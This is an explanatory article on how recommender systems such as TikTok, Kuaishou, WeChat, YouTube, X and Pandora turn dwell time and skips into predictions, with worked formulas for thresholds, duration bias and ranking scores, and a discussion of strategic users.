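# Dwell time and skipping as implicit feedback in recommender systems, and how users can game these signals

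## What are dwell time and skips, and why do recommender systems use them?

A recommender system is software that uses records of past behaviour to choose which items, such as videos, songs, news articles, products or posts, to show a person. On many services, the most plentiful record is how long the person stayed with each item before moving on. Researchers call this dwell time, or, for video and music, watch time or listening time. An early skip occurs when the person leaves within the first seconds, though the exact cutoff varies between studies. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on the short-video app TikTok and counted 0.2 to 2 seconds of viewing as a skip.

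People who know that a service measures how long they spend on each item can linger or skip on purpose. The data then partly reflects what they want the system to infer, which makes it harder to interpret.

Suppose a person on TikTok watches a 40-second clip about baking bread to the end, then swipes away football highlights after one second. They have pressed no button and rated nothing, but the service can now use the fact that they finished the first video and skipped the second. TikTok's public description of its system lists the videos a user has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped among the inputs.

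The system uses those two facts to choose what to show next. It retrieves a large pool of eligible videos, and its models estimate how likely this person is to finish, skip, like or share each one, or to spend a certain amount of time on it. The system combines these estimates into one score per video and ranks the videos by it. Other bread videos should now score a little higher and football videos a little lower. A further check replaces videos that are too similar to each other, for instance because they share a soundtrack. The system then records the person's reactions to the new batch and uses them to choose the next one.

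A user's recommendations also depend on other people's records. TikTok explains that if two users have engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that a third video one of them engaged with will also appeal to the other. One person's watching can therefore change a stranger's feed, which makes it possible for groups to steer what others see.

### Why behaviour displaced ratings

A like, a star rating or a tap on "Not Interested" is explicit feedback, an action that a person takes to state a preference. Watching, lingering and skipping are implicit feedback, behaviour from which someone else infers a preference. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (Decker, 2025) gives the usual account of the trade-off. Explicit feedback is clear but scarce, because most people don't consistently rate things, while implicit feedback is abundant but noisy.

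The scarcity of ratings became obvious in the 1990s. GroupLens recommended messages on Usenet, a network of text discussion groups older than the web. Konstan, Miller and colleagues (1997), in *GroupLens*, reported on a seven-week public trial in which 250 registered users entered 47,569 ratings, or about 190 each. Usenet carried at least 50,000 new messages a day, and in the busy groups users rated as few as 1% to 2% of the articles. Rating took at most one extra keystroke, so physical effort was probably not the obstacle. Informal feedback suggested that people preferred not to think about what rating an article deserved. More than half of those who signed up stopped rating actively after a couple of weeks.

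Dwell time can be measured for every item a person sees, whether or not they would rate it, and requires no effort beyond the watching or reading they were already doing. Claypool, Le and colleagues (2001) made the same case for web browsing in *Implicit Interest Indicators*, and added that stopping to rate a page can disrupt the way people read.

Skips can supply negative evidence, at least in the right kind of interface. When a shopper doesn't click on something in a catalogue, they may dislike it or may never have noticed it, and Decker calls this lack of clear negative feedback a central difficulty with implicit data. A feed that fills the screen with one video at a time removes much of the ambiguity, because the person had the video in front of them and left. On TikTok, swiping is also the ordinary way to use the app, while the "Not Interested" button, which rejects a video explicitly,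 is in the Share menu or behind a long press, as Kaplan and colleagues point out.

TikTok's models still use explicit feedback, predicting likes, comments and "Not Interested" taps as well as whether a user will finish or skip a video. Behaviour matters most when a system has little other information, as in the cold start, when it knows little about a new user and tries varied items. Kaplan and colleagues contrast TikTok, which starts inferring a newcomer's interests from signals such as how long they watch particular videos, with networks where newcomers begin by choosing whom to follow.

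### Reading time as a stand-in for a rating

The idea that time spent on an item indicates interest is much older than video feeds. Morita and Shinoda (1994), in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval*, wanted to filter incoming messages without making readers describe their interests, which added work for people who already had too much to read. Oard and Kim describe Morita and Shinoda's study in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*. Over six weeks, eight Usenet readers gave explicit feedback on messages while the researchers recorded how long they spent reading them. Reading time correlated strongly with the explicit feedback.

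In a filtering simulation, Morita and Shinoda treated every message that a user had read for more than 20 seconds as relevant. Surprisingly, this worked better than using the messages that the user had explicitly rated as relevant, improving both recall (the share of relevant messages that the filter finds) and precision (the share of the messages it picks that are relevant).

Because the earlier study had only eight participants, the GroupLens trial provides important support for its result. In this larger and more natural test, Konstan and colleagues found that predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings, a weaker result than the earlier study's. They also found that the link between reading time and rating held regardless of the article's length.

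Claypool and colleagues studied the same question on the web. They built a browser that recorded clicks, mouse movement, scrolling and elapsed time, and asked users to rate each page on a five-point scale as they left it. More than 80 people used it to visit more than 2,500 pages. Time on the page and the amount of scrolling both correlated with the ratings, but the number of mouse clicks did not.

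In their slides on the *Curious Browsers* project, Brown and Claypool report a median time on a page of 13.4 seconds at one end of the rating scale and 26.8 seconds, twice as long, at the other. They also gave time a "rough accuracy" of about 70% as a predictor, but that number deserves little weight because they counted a prediction as false only if it missed the user's rating by more than two points. On a five-point scale, guessing three for every page would never miss by that much. In a second study, with about 80 people and 1,000 pages, the result for time on the page was not statistically significant.

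The early work supports only the claim that, on average, people spend longer on things they rate highly. What counts as "long" depends on the material. Oard and Kim cite experiments from 2000 in which readers typically spent more time on relevant journal abstracts than earlier studies had reported for relevant Usenet messages, so a 20-second rule tuned on one would work poorly on the other. In the same experiments, every printed document was relevant, but many had short reading times. Presumably some readers took the printouts away with them.

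### From stand-in to objective

Most of these studies judged time by how well it could replace ratings. Engineers can also use time without reference to ratings by making it part of the learned objective, the quantity that they train a system to predict and that the system uses to rank items.

According to Oard and Kim, an early Usenet filter called InfoScope, described in a 1993 study by Stevens, predicted how long a reader would spend on a new article from the time they had spent on similar ones, then selected articles with long predicted times. They note that this assumes that the longer people spend reading an article, the more desirable it is.

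A current example comes from the social network X, formerly Twitter. According to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code, a model estimates the probability that a user will take each of 15 actions on a post. Dwelling is one of them, next to liking, replying, reposting, blocking the author and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

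Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, which lower a post's ranking. The list has no separate entry for scrolling past a post, whereas TikTok's models predict skips directly.

Objectives like these are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the one that matters. TikTok can observe that someone watched the bread clip for forty seconds, but not whether it was worth their time. TikTok (2023) calls finishing a longer video from beginning to end a "strong indicator of interest" and says it gets more weight than a weak indicator, such as the viewer and the creator being in the same country. That ordering is sensible, but even a strong indicator doesn't measure interest directly.

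### The exogeneity assumption

Getting from seconds to preferences takes an assumption, which Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, spell out. Recommender systems typically treat behaviour as exogenous: a person's reaction depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. For one person whose tastes stay fixed, this means

P(reaction | item, algorithm) = P(reaction | item)

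The person would be equally likely to finish the bread clip whether the system ranked videos by watch time, ranked them by likes or picked them at random.

The assumption is convenient because platforms keep training their systems on past behaviour, and it lets them treat records collected under last year's algorithm as a fair guide to how people will behave under this year's. If the assumption is false, a platform may draw the wrong lessons from those records, because they reflect how people behaved towards last year's algorithm.

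Cen and colleagues give an example of what the assumption rules out. A Spotify user comes across a "guilty pleasure" song but ignores it because they worry that playing it will lead to a run of similar songs. If they had believed that the system did not respond to what they played, they might well have listened to the whole song. They enjoy the song equally in both cases, but their beliefs about the algorithm, even if wrong, change what they do.

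In this literature, a naive user reacts only to the item in front of them, while a strategic user also considers how their reaction will change later recommendations. Platforms encourage something close to naive use. TikTok says the best way to curate the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". The people in the 2001 browser study were effectively naive users. Brown and Claypool note that they did not know the purpose of the experiment. Their behavior also did not affect any feed, so they had no reason to manage their reading times. In an experiment with a music player, Cen and colleagues found that people who do have a reason to manage their behavior act differently.

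### Noise, regret and deliberate signals

Suppose a log shows that someone watched a 40-second clip of a car crash to the end. This person may want more clips of car crashes, as most people would infer, or may not, for any of several different reasons. The log entry would be the same in every case.

Dwell time is a noisy signal, since a clip may keep playing after a viewer puts the phone down to answer the door. Decker's examples of noise are an accidental click and a purchase made as a gift for someone else. As long as such errors are unrelated to what is on the screen, they should mostly average out over a few hundred videos.

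Perhaps the person did watch the crash, couldn't look away, and wished afterwards that the app would stop showing them such things. The log is then accurate and the behaviour sincere, but what the person watches differs from what they value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomised experiment on Twitter that examines this gap by comparing engagement, as users' revealed preferences, with a more reflective notion of what they prefer. Collecting more data doesn't close the gap, since the person will probably watch the next crash as well. The exogeneity assumption can still hold, though, because they would have watched the crash whichever algorithm had shown it to them.

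A user may also let a boring clip run as a deliberate signal, because they like its creator and believe that a full watch will bring more of that creator's videos. Cen and colleagues describe a TikTok user who, for the same reason, "hearts" a video without having enjoyed it. They distinguish this behaviour from the inner conflict between "junk" and "healthy" content that other researchers have studied, because a strategic user need not be conflicted. Strategic users know what they want and are often trying to help the system learn it, so "gaming" can be a harsh word for what they do.

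More data won't remove deliberate signals either. Unlike the car-crash viewer, someone who signals on purpose will change their behaviour when the platform changes its algorithm, or even when a new rumour about the algorithm spreads. A correction based on one month's records may therefore not fit the next month's.

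## How are seconds and skips turned into a prediction of what someone wants?

A recommender system logs each viewing as an event. If someone watches a 40-second bread clip to the end and swipes away football highlights after one second, the log contains two rows, each with a user, a video, a time and a number of seconds. Engineers clean these rows, decide which durations count as interest or rejection, and convert the seconds to a more useful scale. They then train a model to predict the same quantities for items the person hasn't seen, and combine its predictions into a score. At each step, companies make different choices about how much a second of viewing should count.

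### Cleaning the log

*DynamiX* (Roychowdhury, Holeman and colleagues, 2025) describes the records that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses for advertising. Meta logs a view of an ordinary post only if at least half of it was visible and the person viewed it for at least 250 milliseconds. If someone scrolls past faster than that, Meta records no view, not even a negative one.

The logs for ads still contained many unrealistic dwell times, from a few milliseconds to several hours. The longest presumably came from people who walked away with the app open. The team removed these outliers before calculating anything. Meta also logs views and clicks through separate systems, so the record of a view often arrived up to a minute after the record of the click it led to. The team added a 60-second buffer when matching the two.

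In the cleaned data, people on average looked longer at ads in the five minutes before they clicked on or otherwise engaged with one. For some users, though, the relationship was weak or even negative, and it could change over a single day. A rule that fits the average user may therefore make wrong predictions for many individuals.

### Setting a threshold

The simplest way to use dwell time is to choose a cut-off and treat any longer visit as a sign of interest. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023) did this to address clickbait in Top Stories, the article feed in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. A model trained on clicks alone gives the same weight to a click on a misleading headline that someone left after two seconds as to a click on an article they read to the end.

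One study of WeChat replaced the click with the "valid read", a click followed by at least about 15 seconds of dwell time. The logarithm of dwell time on WeChat roughly follows a bell curve, and the cut-off is one standard deviation below its mean. About 19% of clicks fell short of it.

A single cut-off would be unfair to short items and would discard much of the limited data on people who rarely use the feed, so the team made two exceptions. A visit below the cut-off still counts if the user clicked on fewer than seven items in the past week, or if it was longer than the shortest 10% of visits to that item. Visits under five seconds never count. The exceptions account for about a tenth of all valid reads. A six-second visit by an occasional user is therefore used as a positive training example, but the same visit by a regular reader might not be.

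Short-video apps often use one watch-time cut-off to infer interest and another to infer rejection. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system at Kuaishou, a large Chinese video app. The system labels a view as a skip if it lasts less than three seconds. It labels a view as positive if it lasts longer than half of other people's views of the same video, and as strongly positive if it lasts longer than 60% of them. Comparing views of the same video reduces duration bias, the advantage that long videos have when a system only counts seconds.

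Under Kuaishou's rule, the one-second view of the football highlights is a skip, and so is a 2.8-second view, which is longer than any skip in Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok experiment. Skip rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### Deciding how much extra seconds count

A threshold treats a 16-second read and a ten-minute read as equal. Raw seconds give long reads too much weight, since one ten-minute read counts as much as forty 15-second reads. Many engineers compromise by taking the logarithm of the time. An increase from 5 to 15 seconds then adds as much as an increase from 200 to 600, because both triple the time.

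Xie and colleagues thought that even this gave too much credit to very long reads. They assumed that readers need a minimum time to get anything from an article and that, after a while, each extra second tells them less. Their normalised dwell time is an S-shaped function of the number of seconds, T:

normalised time = 2.319 / (1 + exp(−(T − 15) / 20)) − 0.744

The curve is steepest at 15 seconds, the cut-off for a valid read, and almost flat after 200. Putting a few durations into both formulas shows how much they differ:

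| Seconds on the article | Natural logarithm | Normalised dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.132 |
| 15 | 2.71 | 0.416 |
| 60 | 4.09 | 1.354 |
| 200 | 5.30 | 1.575 |
| 600 | 6.40 | 1.575 |

The choice of scale also affects how easily someone can influence the system. Under WeChat's formula, keeping an article open for an hour to promote it has no more effect than closing it after four minutes. If the system used raw seconds, the hour would count fifteen times as much.

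The WeChat model has two parts. One predicts whether a showing (a single display of an item to a person) will lead to a valid read. The other predicts the same thing, but its training gives each valid read a weight equal to its normalised dwell time. The system ranks articles by the sum of the two predictions.

In a test on past data, this model reached an AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.781 for a model trained only on clicks. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. But the test measured how well the models predicted valid reads, which favours a model trained on them. The live experiment is better evidence. Over seven days and nearly five million users, training on valid reads raised the click-through rate (the share of showings that people click on) by 1.9%, and adding normalised dwell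 time brought the gain to 2.6%.

Dwell time fell, which Xie and colleagues expected because they had stopped giving extra credit for very long reads. They argue that a good recommender should help people get useful information efficiently. A company that trained its recommender to maximize total reading time might have called the same experiment a failure.

### YouTube's weighted clicks

Other systems predict the number of seconds. The best-known early method comes from a paper that YouTube's engineers published in 2016, when people usually started a video by picking it from a list. According to *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of that paper, the engineers used a technique called weighted logistic regression to predict expected watch time.

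Ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability p that something will happen, here a click. It works through the odds, p / (1 − p), which it models as

p / (1 − p) = exp(Wx + b)

where x describes the user and the video, and training sets W and b. YouTube changed how much each training example counts. A clicked showing has a weight equal to the seconds watched and an unclicked showing has a weight of one, according to notes on the paper under the misspelt title *Video Recommednation*. To rank videos, the system then uses the odds instead of the probability.

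*Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016* (2020) points out that the paper does not make clear why this works, and gives an explanation that assumes clicks are rare. A slightly different derivation also gives the size of the error.

Take N showings that look identical to the model. People click on k of them and watch for S seconds in total. Training looks for the p that minimises

−S × log(p) − (N − k) × log(1 − p)

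Setting the derivative to zero gives S / p = (N − k) / (1 − p), and therefore

odds = S / (N − k)

YouTube wanted the average watch time per showing, S / N. The odds differ from this only by leaving the clicked showings out of the denominator, which makes them too high by a factor of 1 / (1 − c), where c is the click rate, k / N.

Suppose a video has 1,000 showings and 50 clicks, and people who click watch for 120 seconds on average. Total watch time is 6,000 seconds, so the true average is 6.0 seconds per showing. The odds are 6,000 / 950, or about 6.3. This error of about 5% does little harm, especially since other videos in the list will have errors of a similar size.

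This stops being true in a feed that plays videos automatically, where nearly every showing is a view. Suppose one video is shown 1,000 times and gets 950 views averaging 20 seconds. Its true average is 19 seconds per showing, but its odds are 19,000 seconds watched divided by 50 showings without a view, or 380. A second video, also shown 1,000 times, gets 900 views averaging 30 seconds, so its true average is 27 seconds and its odds are 270. The method ranks the second video lower even though people watch it for longer. If every showing counts as a view, there are no negative examples and the odds have no upper limit.

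Engineers can correct the arithmetic by adding one negative training example for every showing, including those that people clicked on. The denominator then becomes N, and the odds equal the average exactly. They can also drop the click model and predict watch time directly.

Tubi, a video-streaming service, took the second route. Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems* describes how Tubi replaced a weighted click model with Tweedie regression, which suits data with mostly zeros and a few very large values. Watch time follows this pattern when most showings lead to no viewing. Tubi's revenue from on-demand video rose by 0.4% and watch time by 0.15%, while a simpler measure of how often people started watching fell slightly.

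### Predicting a range instead of a number

A ranking system may only need to know whether a person will stay for a short, medium or long time. *ORCA* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) follows a common practice for articles by dividing the logarithm of dwell time into eight equal intervals and training a model to predict the right one. The same model also predicts clicks, because they are much more plentiful and what it learns from one task can help with the other.

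This sharing distorted the dwell-time predictions. The data had 7.7 click labels for every dwell-time label, so the shared layers, which hold more than 90% of the model's parameters, mostly learned what makes people click. Clickbait attracts many clicks and short visits, so the model took a shortcut and predicted short visits for most items with a high click rate, including good ones. It also wrongly predicted long visits for many items that few people clicked on. Its predictions were concentrated in the shortest and longest bins, although many real visits fell in between.

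Luo and colleagues trained an extra component to estimate how much of the dwell-time prediction came from this shortcut, then subtracted that amount. Across three datasets, measures of dwell-time prediction improved by 10.6% on average without hurting click prediction. On one dataset, the average error of a widely used model fell from 1.45 bins to 1.18. These tests used past data, and an error of more than one bin is still large when there are only eight bins.

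If live systems share the problem, small differences in how long someone stays may barely affect their recommendations. A person could get the same prediction whether they read carefully for 30 seconds or 60.

### Training on skips

Kuaishou uses skips mainly because it has so many of them. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* that taps on options such as "not interested" were far too rare to help much in training, while skips were almost as common as views of adequate length. They counted a view as positive if it lasted more than half of the video and as a skip if it lasted under three seconds. Their two datasets, from Kuaishou and WeChat's video service, contained more than 15 million labelled views, about a third of them skips.

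SASRec is a model that predicts the next item from the sequence of earlier ones. Such models usually learn by comparing items a person watched with random items they have never seen, which serve as negative examples. Adding skipped videos to the negative examples, the obvious way to use these labels, made SASRec's recommendations worse. AUC fell from 0.583 to 0.551 on the Kuaishou data and from 0.645 to 0.568 on the WeChat data.

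The probable explanation is that the system had already selected the skipped video for this person, often from the same specific category as the videos they watched. A model that treats a skipped video as the opposite of their tastes will learn to avoid things they like.

The team's alternative divides a person's interests into several "sub-interests", such as a style, a creator or a kind of music, and uses recent skips to infer which one currently matters. It also trains on two separate comparisons, one between watched and random videos and one between watched and skipped videos. AUC rose to 0.636 on the Kuaishou data and 0.661 on the WeChat data. The paper measures its gains against SASRec, which makes them look somewhat larger than they would against another existing model that had already reached 0.611 on the Kuaishou data without learning from skips.

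Kuaishou's deployed system attaches three flags to each video in a person's history, recording whether the view was positive, strongly positive or a skip. The model uses this history, along with information about the user, the candidate video and the page, to predict how likely each outcome is for the candidate. The ranking score is a weighted sum of these predictions, with a negative weight for a predicted skip. A skip can therefore lower a video's score in two ways, by changing the history the model uses and by serving as a training label for the negatively weighted outcome.

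Pan and colleagues tested this system live for a week on a 5% sample of users. The number of active users rose by 0.055% and time in the app by about 0.15%. Use of the button for reducing similar videos fell by 0.251%, and positive answers to a satisfaction questionnaire rose by 1.06%. Effects this small can still matter commercially on an app of Kuaishou's size. The questionnaire is the most useful evidence, because time in the app could have risen without people being any happier.

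The test can't isolate the value of skips because the comparison system lacked the component that uses all three flags. Some of the gains may come from the two positive flags.

Kuaishou followed more than 600,000 users over six months and found that those who gave more negative feedback received more varied recommendations. The system may have responded to their skips by recommending something different, or people with varied tastes may skip more.

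### Combining the predictions

Most large platforms now predict several reactions and combine them. According to *Ranking and content*, Meta uses both explicit and implicit feedback. It also surveys people about whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts they would find worthwhile. TikTok's public description gives no numbers for its signals.

X has disclosed much more. Its May 2026 documentation gave the scoring formula but not the weights' values. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X released the working values on 13 August 2026.

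*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take the action, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is a misreading. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect because their predicted probabilities are tiny.

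Dwell time appears twice in the August code. The prediction of whether a person will dwell at all has a weight of zero. The predicted number of seconds has a weight of 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds would add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. A more typical prediction of ten seconds adds 0.04, the same as an 8% chance of a like. Even this small amount can matter, because the system can predict some dwell time for every post, while most posts have only a slim chance of a like from any one viewer.

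X changes these weights often. Mick's thread on the code released in early December 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists 0.708 for a like and 0.385 for opening a post and staying at least ten seconds. The formula for videos over 30 seconds includes a prediction of whether the viewer will finish, but its weight is zero. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, so an explicit rejection counts for far more than any plausible change in dwell time.

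X may soon give dwell time more weight. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. This would take X further from the first ranking formula Twitter released, which apparently did not use predictions of dwelling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* approved of that omission, arguing that optimising for such behaviour promotes "trashy content" that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share it.

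X adjusts the weighted sum before ranking posts. In the August code, posts from accounts that a person doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%. X can also reuse a batch of scored posts for three minutes, so someone who lingers on a post and immediately refreshes the feed may see no effect, even if their behaviour will change later predictions.

### How one skip can change the order

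To see the steps together, take a made-up video app that uses this score:

score = 2 × P(finish) + 4 × P(like) − 1 × P(skip)

Before the person in the earlier example swiped away the football highlights, the app had two more videos ready, one about football and one about gardening, with the football video ranked slightly higher. The app logged the one-second view and counted it as a skip because it passed the 250-millisecond minimum but lasted less than three seconds. After adding this skip to the person's history, the model raised the probability that they would skip the next football video from 20% to 30% and slightly lowered the probability that they would finish it.

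| Candidate video | P(finish) | P(like) | P(skip) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, before the skip | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gardening, before and after | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Football, after the skip | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

Gardening now comes first. Without the skip term in the formula, football would still have led by 1.16 to 1.10, so the reversal depends on the app giving predicted skips a negative weight. It also depends on how far one skip moves the predictions. The change would probably be much smaller than in this example for someone with thousands of views on record, and it could be larger for a new user.

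## What do a long dwell and an early skip reveal when nobody is gaming them?

Dwell time can mislead a recommender system even when nobody is trying to influence it. Suppose a person watches 9 seconds of a 10-second clip and 30 seconds of a 5-minute video. The video has more than three times the watch time, but the person watched 90% of the clip and only 10% of the video.

Both comparisons are unfair because the videos differ in length. One viewing of the clip could not have lasted 30 seconds, however much the person enjoyed it, and reaching 90% of the longer video would have taken four and a half minutes. This problem, called duration bias, also affects skips. Under Kuaishou's three-second rule, leaving after 2.9 seconds counts as a skip whether the person has seen most of a 4-second clip or about 1% of the 5-minute video.

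The GroupLens trial did not find this problem with Usenet articles. Readers can skim a long article or linger over a short one, whereas a video plays at a set pace and then ends.

### Comparing videos of equal length

Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, point out that duration bias can reinforce itself. A system designed to maximise watch time recommends long videos more often, then trains on records in which long videos are over-represented.

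Their correction compares each view only with views of videos of about the same length. It divides the training data into groups by duration. Within group g, it replaces the watch time w with its rank:

q = F_g(w)

where F_g(w) is the share of views in the group that lasted no longer than w. A model then learns to predict q for a given user and video.

Suppose that most people watch 10-second clips to the end, so only 40% of views in that group last 9 seconds or less. Suppose also that 70% of people who start a 5-minute video leave within 30 seconds. With these made-up figures, the three measures give:

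| Measure | 9 seconds of a 10-second clip | 30 seconds of a 5-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 9 | 30 |
| Share of the video watched | 90% | 10% |
| Rank among videos of similar length | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Here the longer video ranks higher, because most videos of that length are watched for less than 30 seconds. On an app where people usually stayed with 5-minute videos, the clip could rank higher instead. Groups that span a wide range of durations still have some duration bias, but narrower groups may have too few views to give reliable ranks.

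In the last step, the method converts the predicted rank back into seconds:

predicted watch time = F_g⁻¹(predicted q)

Zhan and colleagues do this because they want to remove only part of the effect of duration. They treat its influence on which videos the system shows as the source of the bias, but they want to keep its real effect on how long people watch. A company that ranks videos by the final number will therefore still favour long ones to some extent. For example, a rank of 0.70 corresponds to 30 seconds in the 5-minute group, but to no more than about 10 seconds in the 10-second group. q is more useful than the final number for working out which video a person prefers.

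The method beat existing ones on past data and in live experiments. Those tests are good evidence that it predicts watch time well, but weaker evidence about whether the rank measures interest.

### Estimating how long someone would have watched

Everyone who finishes a 10-second clip gets the same rank, even if one of them was about to leave and another would happily have watched for ten minutes. In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that the share of completed views with explicit feedback varied in real data, so finishing a video probably doesn't always indicate the same level of interest.

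They try to estimate the counterfactual watch time, c, which is how long the person would have watched if the video had been long enough. For a video of duration d, the log contains only

w = min(c, d)

If the person left early, c equals the recorded time. If they finished, the log reveals only that c was at least d. Statisticians call this censoring, and they face the same problem in a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive. The usual solution is to treat the two kinds of record differently. In outline, training looks for the model that maximises

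∏ f(w) over unfinished views × ∏ P(c ≥ d) over finished views

where f is the probability density of c. An unfinished view counts as evidence for one particular watch time, and a finished view counts as evidence for any watch time of at least d.

A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Assume that viewers of a given video are equally likely to leave at every second. The formula then reduces to

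average c = total seconds watched / number of unfinished views

Ten people see the 10-second clip. Six finish it, and the others leave after 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. They watch for 80 seconds in total, or 8 seconds each on average. Dividing the total by the number of people who left early gives an estimated average of c of 80 / 4 = 20 seconds. Ten people also see the 5-minute video. They watch for 18 seconds on average and none of them finish, so the estimate is 180 / 10 = 18 seconds. The clip is slightly ahead on this estimate, although the longer video's average recorded time is more than twice as long.

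Zhao and colleagues' own model treats watching as an activity with benefits and costs, so c is the point at which the viewer has got as much as they can from the video. The model then converts c into an estimate of interest that accounts for the cost of watching. In experiments on three real datasets and in a live test, this made recommendations more accurate and reduced duration bias.

The main weakness is that nobody can observe the extra seconds. The 20-second estimate in the example depends on the assumption that people would have kept leaving at the same rate after the clip ended. If the six who finished were only waiting for the punchline, they might all have left at second 11.

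### Errors on new videos

In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues at Kuaishou describe two other kinds of error, both unrelated to length. Clickbait creates false positives. False negatives can occur when someone who is tired of browsing scrolls past a video too quickly to take it in, or overlooks it because of its position.

They argue that new videos, which already pose a cold-start problem for recommender systems, suffer most from both causes of error. Kuaishou counts a video as new if it is at most 24 hours old and has fewer than 50,000 views. There were 37.7% more new videos in the top tenth of clickbait scores than in the bottom tenth. In a million sessions, new videos' share of the last three positions was 28.3% higher than their share of the first three. These figures show that new videos are more exposed to both causes, but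 not how many labels are wrong.

Kuaishou's remedy is to adjust a surprising reaction to a new video using what it knows about older ones. The system finds established videos with similar content, predicts how interested the person would be in each, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the closest matches. It then trains on a compromise:

corrected label = (1 − a) × recorded label + a × predicted label

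a = t / (1 + t)

The uncertainty t is larger when the video is newer and when the recorded reaction is further from the model's prediction. Suppose someone passes over a new gardening video, so the recorded label is 0, but the model predicts 0.9 from similar videos. If t is 0.5, the prediction's weight a is one third and the corrected label is 0.3. Because t stays below 1, the person's reaction always has more than half the weight.

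Chen and colleagues report that the method significantly improved several commercial metrics for new videos after Kuaishou deployed it. The method relies on people's interests being fairly stable, so that a surprising reaction is more likely to be a mistake than a change of mind. If someone has lost interest in gardening, or is skipping gardening videos on purpose, the system would partly undo their skips of new ones.

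### Why people skip songs they like

Music is a good place to study skips because people hear the same song many times, and a listener can love a song but not want to hear it now. *Why People Skip Music?* (Meggetto and Levine, 2023) gives the example of someone who skips a song they like because they recently heard it elsewhere. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (Mei, Bembom and Ehmann, 2024) notes that users of the internet radio service Pandora may give a song a thumbs-up and later skip it because the service has played it too often.

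The wrong mood or setting can also lead someone to skip a song they like. Pandora organises music into stations, each with its own style. Someone may like both jazz and rock but not want them in the same session. Users sometimes give a song a thumbs-up on one station and a thumbs-down on another. A system that records only the song and the skip has no record of the reason and may stop playing the song everywhere.

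People also have different skipping habits. Meggetto and Levine describe earlier work in which researchers sorted Spotify listening sessions into four types: mostly listening, mostly skipping, listening and then skipping, and skipping before settling down to listen. The type varied with session length, time of day and kind of playlist. A skip by someone who rarely skips is probably stronger evidence of dislike than one of fifteen skips in a row by someone looking for the right song.

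To find out what predicts a skip, Meggetto and Levine trained a model on Spotify sessions of 10 to 20 songs. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model with one point each time it correctly predicted whether the listener would skip a song. They then examined which information the model relied on most.

Information about the listener's behaviour, such as which action had started the current song, was more useful for predicting skips than information about the song or the context, such as the time of day. This fits the idea that a skip often reflects how someone is using the service at that moment more than what the song sounds like. It isn't proof, because the dataset's description of a song may leave out whatever put the listener off. The analysis also found temporal leakage, meaning that some records contained information a system wouldn't have at the moment of prediction.

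### How much does a skip resemble a thumbs-down?

Pandora's listeners can skip a song or rate it, so its records allow a direct comparison of skips and ratings. The training data that Mei and colleagues used had about 13 skips and 4 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. About a third of the users in it had skipped songs but given no thumbs-up.

The team trained a model to predict which songs a listener would give a thumbs-up. For each event in a listener's history, the model adds together embeddings (lists of numbers learned during training) for the song, the station, the event's position in the history and the type of feedback. If skips and thumbs-down implied the same thing about what a listener will like next, the model could learn the same embedding for both.

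The researchers compared the embeddings using cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The results were:

| Pair of feedback types on Pandora | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Skip and thumbs-down | 0.82 |
| Skip and thumbs-up | 0.16 |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 0.00 |

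A skip is therefore much closer to a thumbs-down than to a thumbs-up, but it has slightly more in common with a thumbs-up than a thumbs-down does. This may be because people sometimes skip songs they like but have heard too often, although the study didn't test this explanation.

The 0.82 similarity doesn't translate to "82% dislike", for two reasons. The researchers used both skips and thumbs-down as negative examples in training, which may have pushed their embeddings closer together. Similarity values also can't be compared directly between services. On Piki, another music service in the study, the similarity between thumbs-up and thumbs-down was 0.39, higher than the similarity between skips and thumbs-up on Pandora. That doesn't mean Piki's users like the songs they reject. An embedding captures how an event helps to predict later ones, and even a thumbs-down reveals something about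 the kind of music a person was listening to.

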